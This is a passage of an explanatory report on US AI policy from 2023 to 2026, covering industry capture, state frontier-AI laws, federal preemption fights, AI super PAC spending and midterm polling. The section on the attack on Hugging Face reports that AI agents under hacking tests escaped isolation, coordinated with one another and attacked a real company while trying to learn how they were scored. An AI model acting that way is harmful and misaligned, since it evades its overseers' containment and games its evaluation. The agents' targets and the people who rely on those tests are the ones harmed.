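The Senate's AI Insight Forums were private, but they did not give a small group control of policy. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began the series of nine in September 2023 and closed them to the public and the press. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, attended the first. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other critics complained that senators could not question them in public. But Schumer also invited trade union leaders, civil-rights advocates and academic critics of the industry. About 150 people attended at least one forum, and Congress passed no broad AI law afterwards.

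Some groups have lost influence since then. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025), a policy manager at the research organisation Data & Society recalls the November 2023 workshop that launched plans for the American institute. Officials had proposed a working group on society and technology but turned it into one on safety and security. The earlier plan had also included academics and civil-society groups as formal partners, but when the Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025, it described the new centre as "industry's primary point of contact".

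The centre also suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports on certain AI systems, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. Their questions show that outsiders are watching, but a letter from Congress doesn't give outsiders access to unpublished safety tests.

The European Union tried a more open process when it drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and around 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and civil-society groups, could comment on successive drafts. Developers also had their own workshops with the experts, and two campaign groups complained that these gave developers privileged access. The final text appeared in July 2025, and Meta refused to sign it. Industry still influenced the code, but critics could read and dispute the drafts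 before the experts finished.

Two other investigations needed neither an invitation from the AI policy community nor access to a secret model to begin. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google's parent company and xAI, to provide information about how their chatbots affect children. In January 2026, California's attorney general began investigating xAI over sexualised images made with its Grok chatbot.

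### Has the industry captured policy?

Regulatory capture and a closed policy community can exist separately. A small group of experts might make good rules in private, and a crowded public debate might end with rules that mainly serve industry. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts industry influence as capture only when it produces a policy that harms the public interest.

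Wei conducted 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people in the United States. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None of them worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

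| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics, for example through research funding | 10 |
| Control of information about the models | 9 |
| Officials' deference to technical or social status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

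Most of the interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy, although many were worried about its influence. Most thought the likely result of that influence was weak rules or none, rather than the strict rules that economists often suspect big companies want in order to keep out smaller competitors. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. The former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know more than anyone else, and compared this to debating the military using the military's own statistics.

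The sample is small, and giving interviewees a list of channels may have prompted them to mention more channels. The interviews also took place before the testing agreements, the June orders and the accord. They help show how companies try to influence policy, but they can't show how successful the companies have been since.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues reach a much harsher conclusion. They identify 249 instances of capture mechanisms, often accompanied by the argument that regulation stifles innovation, and call the situation an emergency. Their count includes attempts to shape public debate and evade existing laws, so it is better evidence of how widespread these practices are than of whether they changed policy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that a central AI regulator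 would attract too many other interests. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies could lose income to AI and might demand protection from it. If this is right, the policy community around such a regulator could be crowded from the start.

### Are the safety specialists insiders too?

Some critics see AI safety advocates as part of the same circle as the AI companies, though the advocates often present themselves as a check on those companies. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had financed fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of the foundation's leaders, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Moskovitz later invested in Anthropic, and Karnofsky now works there. The study of capture is also connected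 to the foundation, because Wei was a fellow at RAND, a research organisation that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023.

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". He thought warnings about catastrophe would lead to rules that burdened start-ups. Researchers concerned with discrimination or surveillance complain instead that attention to future disasters leaves less for people AI already harms.

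Safety advocates reply that almost everyone who understands these models has worked with the companies, and that a government with no such people would be easier to mislead. The programme that placed the fellows says it doesn't tell them which policies to support. Advocates also point out that they usually want the strictest rules only for the biggest developers, including the ones their funders have invested in. Sacks was himself a technology investor, so he was not a neutral judge of who was acting out of self-interest.

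Both sides are partly right. The safety specialists are clearly insiders in technical testing, where they know the developers personally, move between the same jobs and often decide what to test for. They seem to have much less control over policy, although their access to officials is an advantage. The American institute lost the word "safety" from its name, its reports stopped, and the White House chose an accord that nobody can enforce.

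### Closed for testing, open for damage

Frontier AI is easier to classify if each kind of decision gets its own answer, as with sugar within the larger field of agriculture.

| Decision | Who makes it | How closed is it? |
|---|---|---|
| How to test a model before release | Developers, government institutes and a few invited evaluators | Mostly closed |
| Whether to release it | The developer, sometimes under private pressure from officials | Closed, although disputes can become public |
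| How to audit a company under the accord | The companies and the auditors they hire | Closed so far |
| Who pays for harm | Judges and juries | Open to people with a valid legal claim |
| How to protect children | Legislators, attorneys general, regulators and courts | Open |
| Where to build data centres | Local councils, utility regulators and other officials | Open |

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They didn't need to understand how the company tests for biological weapons to do so. That same month, residents of Tucson, Arizona, who were worried about water and electricity, persuaded their city council to reject a plan to annex land for a huge data centre. Their concerns gave AI specialists no grounds for excluding them from the decision.

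A closed community therefore seems to be forming around testing and release decisions, but it is not yet stable. The companies disagree about how much power the government should have, the officials keep leaving, and the White House can change the arrangement suddenly.

### What would show it hardening?

Secrecy would be one sign of a closed circle, for example if the government kept its testing framework confidential and stopped the centre from resuming publication even after the present disputes had died down. Another sign would be if a few auditors checked all six signatories of the accord, depended on them for most of their income and reported only to the signatories' boards. The accord would then have brought the auditors into the circle but kept it closed to outsiders.

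Agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic on a single bill would also matter, especially if the bill let developers help design their own tests and took power from the states before the federal system worked. If insiders argued less in public, outsiders would lose one of their main ways of learning what is going on, even though the change might look like progress.

Officials could still let other groups into the circle. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the Super Intelligence Force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies. Its report is due around the start of February 2027. If those groups can point to something in it that the companies did not want, the consultation will have given them some influence.

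## Where do the excluded take AI when one forum turns them away?

A group with no say over how officials test frontier models can take its complaint to a state legislature, a court or another committee of Congress. To choose well, it has to consider which venues have authority over the problem, which are sympathetic, what remedies they can offer, how long the process would take and whether a win would spread. These considerations often favor different venues.

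| Venue | What it can do about AI | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| State legislature | Impose the same duties on every developer that does business in the state | Vetoes, lawsuits and federal preemption |
| State attorney general | Investigate companies, sue them under existing laws and enforce new ones | Usually deals with one company at a time |
| Private lawsuit | Win money, and sometimes changes to a product | Somebody must already have suffered harm |
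| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Demand information and act against unfair or deceptive practices | The president's appointees decide what it pursues |
| Congress | Set one rule for the country, fund a regulator and override the states | Chairs and party leaders can refuse to hold a vote |

### Habit and belief

Pralle (2003), in *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, studied campaigners for Canadian forests and found that their choices of venue could be more experimental and less calculated than most earlier research suggested. Groups also picked venues that suited their identity, or changed venue because they had come to see the problem differently.

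In 1993, campaigners against logging at Clayoquot Sound, in British Columbia, worked with Greenpeace to take their case abroad. People would normally complain to the provincial government about how a province uses its land, but people in Germany or Japan may feel entitled to an opinion if the issue is the loss of an ancient forest that matters to the whole world. Demonstrations followed in both countries, and British Columbia made its biggest changes to forest policy in decades. Pralle's book *Branching Out, Digging In* contrasts this with a dispute over four times as much forest in northern California, where supporters of a local logging plan kept most outsiders from noticing.

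Habit can also make a group miss a better venue. Ley and Weber (2015), in *The Adaptive Venue Shopping Framework*, report Pralle's argument that leaders' cultural and ideological leanings give groups fixed preferences for certain venues. They found more flexibility in two campaigns against smoke from farmers burning their grass fields. The Idaho group went to federal court because it had about 400 members, most people in the state lived far from the smoke, and the growers were well organised. The group in neighbouring Washington State first tried working with the other side, then turned to local and state officials. Both won tighter restrictions. Because the study covers only these two successes, it can't show how many other groups stuck with the wrong venue.

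Some of the lawyers who brought the first major suits over chatbots' harm to teenagers were already suing social media companies, and they again argued that the products were defective. They had reason to think the argument would work, but they also used it because they already knew how to make it.

### From a veto to a law in California

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models without considering whether people were using them for anything risky.

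Newsom then asked three academics and policy experts to lead a study, which gave the losers another forum. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) took no position on any particular bill, but it supported protection for whistleblowers, more public information about the models and a system for reporting harmful incidents. Wiener put versions of all three into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but it leaves out the earlier bill's outside audits and shutdown requirement.

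New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, although New York's gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has its own frontier AI law, SB 315. Connecticut passed a broader AI law, SB 5, in 2026, and Governor Ned Lamont signed it even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it.

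State victories don't spread automatically. Pralle's *Timing and Sequence in Agenda Setting and Policy Change* compares campaigns against lawn pesticides in Canada, where more than seventy municipalities restricted the pesticides, and the United States, where far fewer did. She attributes the difference to which side was already organised when the campaigns began and to well-timed changes of venue. After the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that federal law let towns regulate pesticides, American manufacturers took the issue to state legislatures and persuaded most of them to forbid local regulation.

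### Chatbots in court

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after becoming attached to one of its chatbots. In May 2025, the judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as constitutionally protected speech. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 that November. In January 2026, it and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families.

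Garcia won no verdict but helped change a product for every teenager who used it. Regulators and legislators were also pressing the company. However, the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could decide whether a chatbot is a product or its words are speech, so the next family may have to argue the same points again.

State attorneys general can sue without a bereaved family as the plaintiff. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026 under laws that included the state's existing consumer-protection act. But lawsuits and consumer law are of little use against a disaster that hasn't happened yet. A state frontier AI law like California's SB 53 is better suited to that, because a developer can break it by failing to publish a required plan. California's attorney general can enforce SB 53 with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

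Congress could make the courts more useful. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes one bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and another from Representative Lori Trahan that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

### Industry and the White House shop too

Groups also try to keep an issue out of venues they dislike, as Pralle (2006) points out in *The "Mouse That Roared"*. Technology companies have wanted to keep AI regulation out of the states' hands, and they turned to Congress early. Senator Ted Cruz championed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which was included in a budget bill. On 1 July 2025, before any state had enacted a frontier safety law, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

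The vote was mainly a rejection of preemption with nothing in return. By March 2026, Marsha Blackburn, whose amendment removed the moratorium, was promoting a bill that would preempt state AI laws and protect children and creative artists, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*.

President Trump tried the executive branch next. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, replied that a president has no power to cancel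 state laws. He is right that the order could not cancel them by itself, but a state may still hesitate to pass a law that will bring a federal lawsuit and cost it money.

Utah State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, wrote a bill that would make large AI developers publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then ran against a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won with 69.5 per cent of the vote. Many things affect a primary, but opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't stop him from winning.

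The same venue can be friendly to a group on one issue and hostile on another. The FTC, which was investigating chatbots' effects on children, also voted 2 to 0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a policy statement about state AI laws. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC says the agency has no authority to do this. No federal law clearly gives the FTC power over state AI laws, and a policy statement does not bind a court, but companies could quote it when they sue.

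### What happened in Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI Act addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risk, requiring companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in important decisions such as hiring or lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed many important requirements for safety and testing.

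The companies that disliked the act got much of what they wanted without having to win in court. The lawsuits were only part of the reason, since Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it and the legislature had already postponed it once. The rewriting also left open the larger question of whether existing federal law preempts state AI laws in the way the administration claims. No court had ruled on that by the end of November.

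### A ceiling or a floor?

Only Congress can settle that question for the whole country. In June 2026, Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating how developers build AI models, but not how people use them. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two technology trade groups supported the draft and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, opposed it. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers, including Fiefia, warned that companies would use the freeze to get state laws struck down in court.

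In July, Obernolte and Trahan put the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require the developers of the most powerful models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent audits. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In exchange, Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for companies that use AI without building it.

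On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would turn this ceiling into a floor, leaving more protective state laws in place. Suppose Congress required developers to report an incident within seven days. A ceiling that covered existing laws would replace both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline, while a floor would replace only California's. Under the floor, most developers would probably report everything within 72 hours, since that would satisfy every deadline.

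Other comparisons are harder. A state might require faster reports but for fewer kinds of incident, and somebody would have to decide whether its law was more protective. If Congress left that decision to judges, companies might wait years to find out which laws applied to them.

The bill could also lose its Republican support over the floor. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Her version would also add audits and disclosure when developers use AI systems to help build new ones. She had not released its full text. If the present bill lapses in January, its sponsors will have to start again in a Congress where Democrats can't end debate in the Senate on their own or override a veto. Trump has asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that overrides state laws, but a floor would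 leave the strictest ones in force.

### Which committee gets AI?

Members of Congress also disagree about which committees should handle AI. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the June draft, as a single bill, would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its sponsors split it up, and the House Science Committee approved its share in July. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. By mid-September, none of the bills had reached the House floor.

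In February 2025 Obernolte told Axios (2025) that he wanted the House to set up a select committee (a special panel for one subject) on AI, but that existing committees were resisting because they thought it would take away their jurisdiction. Speaker Mike Johnson did not even revive the bipartisan task force that Obernolte had led, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats' AI panel's conflicts*.

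Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, set up a party commission instead. Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office announced that he had made her and Frank Pallone co-chairs because of their positions as the senior Democrats on the Science and the Energy and Commerce committees, which gave the existing committees a place in the commission before it met. Jeffries is now expected to become speaker, and in October he would not rule out a select panel. But in November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI but lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not said where he stands.

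A single committee on AI would give groups shut out of AI policy one set of members and staff to persuade, and a broad bill would no longer have to get through several committees. But a single committee can also shut critics out, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. A select committee would pose less of this risk, because most can hold hearings and investigate but can't send bills to the floor. For the same reason, it would be less useful to anyone who wanted a law.

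Just after the election, more than fifty advocacy groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to choose committee chairs who would reject preemption of stronger state laws and refuse money from the industry's political committees (Bolden, *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*). This was a sensible target because a chair largely decides which bills get a vote. Chairs can usually also issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents (Rio Times, *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape*, 2026). Outsiders who want to see confidential safety tests may get more from a subpoena than from a bill the president won't sign, although the administration may fight the subpoena.

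### Patchwork or experiment?

The industry's main argument for preemption is that fifty states will produce a patchwork of conflicting rules. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects if companies adopt AI faster. The total therefore depends almost entirely on how much he assumes state laws slow adoption.

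The count of bills also exaggerates the problem for frontier developers, because it covers every kind of AI law. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, gave a better example at a debate in Washington on 1 December. Some online safety laws make companies verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Schruers also warned of heavy costs for small businesses, some of which might withdraw from states with difficult rules.

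These costs are real, but Section 9(b) would do little about them. It leaves states free to protect minors and to regulate companies that only use AI, which is where small businesses are most likely to face conflicting rules. It mostly targets laws for frontier developers, and California's puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Companies that large can afford to comply with three or four state laws, especially when legislators have largely copied them from one another.

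On the other side, Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy". Lawyers at DLA Piper thought the June draft in Congress already drew on the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. But there are hardly any results yet, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the RAISE Act hasn't taken effect. If Congress replaces both now, nobody will find out whether a 72-hour deadline works better than a 15-day one.

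A stronger argument for federal law is that a frontier model's effects cross state borders. A developer is unlikely to build one model for California and another for Texas, so Californian legislators may be making rules for Texans who can't vote them out. Fiefia himself said Washington should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. But he objected to a three-year preemption provision because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Butler proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve any direct conflicts.

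A floor comes closest to meeting both concerns, if Congress passes it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic co-chair of the House commission, has tried to persuade companies that they need a federal law by asking whether they want regulation "coming from 17 states", according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026). If states lose the power to act first, companies will have less reason to bargain. None of the three speakers at the December debate expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Fiefia's bill died in Utah's senate, but he plans to reintroduce it in the coming session as a state senator.

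## Do advocates of AI safety gain or lose when the fight widens?

AI safety advocates want rules against severe harm from advanced AI, including people losing control of it. Some help test frontier models, but they have much less influence over policy, so they have a reason to bring in voters. But voters have their own complaints about AI, many of them about data centres or electricity bills.

### Why a bigger audience might help

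Most Americans already want more caution. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC survey from the autumn in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Members of Congress, unlike officials at a testing centre, have to face these people at elections.

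Industry money may also provoke the public. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026 against heavy spending by an industry-funded network. He said afterwards that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors money in politics, thinks the companies underestimated how much people despised data centre construction.

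Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, sees data centres as a symbol of a wider fear of AI. If he is right, people who first get involved over a local data centre may go on to support rules for AI itself. But the fears he lists are about lost jobs, energy prices and "Big Tech oligarchs", not an AI system escaping control.

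### Why it might hurt

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that advocates had politicised the issue too early. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, they pushed for binding rules on models that did not yet exist. The rules would impose immediate costs on companies, while their benefit would be the absence of a future disaster, which is hard to campaign on. Advocates' warnings had also led some officials to expect that AI would greatly help anyone making a pathogen, so advocates lost credibility when early evidence suggested the help was limited.

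Leicht also thought the early campaigns had left advocates with awkward allies and better-organised opponents. An actors' union endorsed California's SB 1047, which let critics say that the bill's supporters just wanted to slow AI down for their own benefit. The bill's opponents now knew each other and could regroup quickly. He would have put more effort into government testing institutes and waited to politicise the issue until the risks were more tangible. He accepted that this advice is less persuasive if a disaster could come without smaller accidents first. The institutes weren't safe from politics either, and the American one was renamed six months after he wrote.

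Schattschneider's idea of displacement suggests further dangers. Disputes about jobs, children and data centres could draw attention away from catastrophic risk, and political parties could take opposite sides. A crude remedy could also replace a careful one, as when European governments gained the power to ban GM crops but the safety tests stayed the same.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Leicht's more tangible risk became real in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, one of the private evaluators, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

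The attack was close to an ideal focusing event for safety advocates because AI systems had carried it out against a real company without anyone asking them to. In the same month, more than 1,000 AI company employees made their appeal about the pace of AI. Like the dissenting radiation scientists at the Atomic Energy Commission's own laboratory, they made it harder to tell the public to trust the experts.

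Politicians responded quickly, at least with proposals. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September. Crowell & Moring expects the new Congress to focus on cybersecurity because of the recent breaches. Besides the bills that would let victims sue, the firm describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write rules for using agents securely. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would make developers report any loss of control over an agent. OpenAI itself called for mandatory national safety rules in September, and the voluntary White House accord later that month also covered hacking by models. But Congress had passed none of the bills by the end of November.

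The attack's effect on voters is harder to establish. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Nobody can tell how much of this concern came from the Hugging Face attack without results for the same question from before July. Many respondents may also have been thinking of human criminals using AI. In a September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but even more worried about people using the models to harm others.

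### What $50.7 million bought

Both sides of the industry funded election campaigns through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants a single national framework that preempts state AI laws, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife. Public First, a rival network started a few months later, supports stricter rules and opposes preemption. Anthropic gave $20 million to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not go to elections, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million.

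Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal campaign records and independent race ratings to track the two networks' spending. They put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores in one Manhattan district. They spent far less after the primaries, and only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that relays more of Sledge's figures, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and Public First had spent $1.1 million. Including the primaries, direct spending comes to about $59 million, so 5 per cent would be roughly $3 million. Leading the Future also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

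Bores lost his primary by about four points, but the result isn't clearly a victory for industry money. According to HR NEWS, Public First's network, which wanted stricter rules, spent about $13.2 million for him, while Leading the Future's spent about $8.2 million against him. A committee backed by Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million on the winner, Micah Lasher, who had the governor's endorsement. Many observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run as the AI industry's enemy. They may be right, but one race with so much money on every side can't prove it.

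Leading the Future could claim clearer wins in other primaries. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after one of the group's committees spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent.

The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* (2026) found that the advertisements usually avoided the subject of AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One told Utah voters that a Democrat had "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement, while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Schattschneider would have recognised this as an attempt to keep the real dispute private, even during a national election.

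The campaign finance and industry observers whom Sledge interviewed thought the networks had pulled back because the public had turned against AI. The timing fits, but ordinary strategy could also explain the pullback. The primary usually decides who wins a safe seat, so a lobby that wants allies in both parties gets more for its money there. Leading the Future still reported $34 million in cash, which it can use in later fights. And because it spent mostly in safe seats, we would learn very little from counting how many of its candidates won in November.

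### What did the 56 per cent mean?

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and several groups said voters had given Congress a mandate on AI. The usual evidence is an NBC News exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called the subject a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called it "major". Crowell & Moring describe that subject as AI and data centres, but Nazzaro and Frazin describe it as data centres alone. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a similar result for "AI data centers".

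The question joined two subjects, so a farmer worried about his well and a programmer worried about a rogue model would have given the same answer. The 56 per cent therefore can't show how many people care about loss of control. It also isn't unusually high. Roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports that more than half called corruption crucial in the AP Voter Poll, a joint survey for the Associated Press and several broadcasters, including CBS and NBC. The poll also found that inflation weighed heavily on the Republicans.

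Polls give a more modest picture when they make people choose between issues or separate the risks. The table compares the exit poll with Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) and the October poll by ABC News and its partners.

| Poll | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Puck, June | Pick their two most important issues | 4% picked AI; 46% picked the cost of living |
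| Pew Research Center, October | Rate the importance of 16 issues to their vote | 44% rated AI very important, which put it 11th |
| ABC News and partners, October | Rate several risks from AI | 73% saw a high risk of hacking, 65% of many lost jobs, 33% of human extinction |
| NBC News exit poll, November | Say how much AI and data centres mattered to their vote | 56% said crucial or major |

The Puck poll came before the Hugging Face attack, so AI may have become more important to voters since. But the difference in questions probably explains more of the gap between 4 and 44 per cent, because a person can think AI is very important and still vote on the price of food. One in three Americans sees a high risk of human extinction, but politicians seem more likely to lose votes over jobs or a local data centre. In Pew's October survey, 61 per cent of voters disliked leaders who supported building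 data centres nearby, and 8 per cent liked such leaders.

### Forty votes on data centres

In November, voters also passed more than 40 measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, an article by survey researchers, counts 40 approved out of 41. The measures included a 180-day moratorium in Maine, a ban on building data centres in Ohio and a ban on one type of battery storage in Kansas. None of these examples regulates how a developer tests a model or what it must do if it loses control of one.

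In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65 per cent opposed having a data centre in their community. When opponents explained why in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of utilities. Another 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, the closest any of the answers came to safety advocates' concerns.

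The measures could still help advocates who mainly want to slow AI down, because developers need data centres to train and run their models. But a company turned away by one town can often build in another, and a 180-day moratorium is short. Opposition may also fade if developers agree to pay for their own power lines. Lori Lodes of Climate Power, an environmental campaign group, said data centres had "really defined affordability" for voters. Lower electricity bills would resolve that complaint without making frontier models any safer.

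Even so, some politicians who campaigned on data centres also want rules on AI itself. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan by opposing local data centres, and he has called for a pause in AI development. His case shows that the two causes can reinforce each other, although one new member among 435 is a small gain.

### Have the parties taken sides?

Republicans and Democrats have begun to move apart on AI, but much less than on climate change. In Pew's October survey, 54 per cent of people backing Democrats for Congress called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34 per cent of those backing Republicans. For the environment and climate, the figures were 66 and 15 per cent. In the September CBS News poll, views on AI did not closely follow party.

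Evidence of change over time is thin because few polls have repeated the same question. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that 63 per cent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Worry rose by 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents, so it must have risen less among Republicans. In April 2026, Americans were roughly split over which party they trusted more on AI. By October, 26 per cent trusted Democrats more and 19 per cent Republicans, while 49 per cent trusted neither. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) similarly found in July that 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party's AI policies.

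President Trump has given his supporters a clear cue by calling warnings about AI a "hoax". In the October ABC News poll, 80 per cent of MAGA Republicans approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49 per cent of other Republicans. Yet 54 per cent of all Republicans thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate it. Safety advocates have a lot to lose, because these Republicans are the people most likely to change their minds if supporting regulation comes to mean opposing Trump.

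Data centres may speed this up. The August survey found that people who opposed them were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party and ideology. The researchers suggest that the issue helped Democrats, but some voters may have turned against data centres because Trump supported them. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas called his state the "epicenter of AI development" but later said it would stop issuing permits for data centres. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, dismissed this as a pause "in name only" and beat him. Republicans who move towards the public's view on AI may therefore get little credit for it, although Abbott's loss had other causes too.

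### Which safety provisions moved?

If wider attention helps safety advocates, their own proposals should have advanced as attention rose, and not only measures on electricity and land.

| Provision | What happened | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports | Became law in California and New York in 2025; no floor vote on a federal version | Advocates and state legislators, before the attack |
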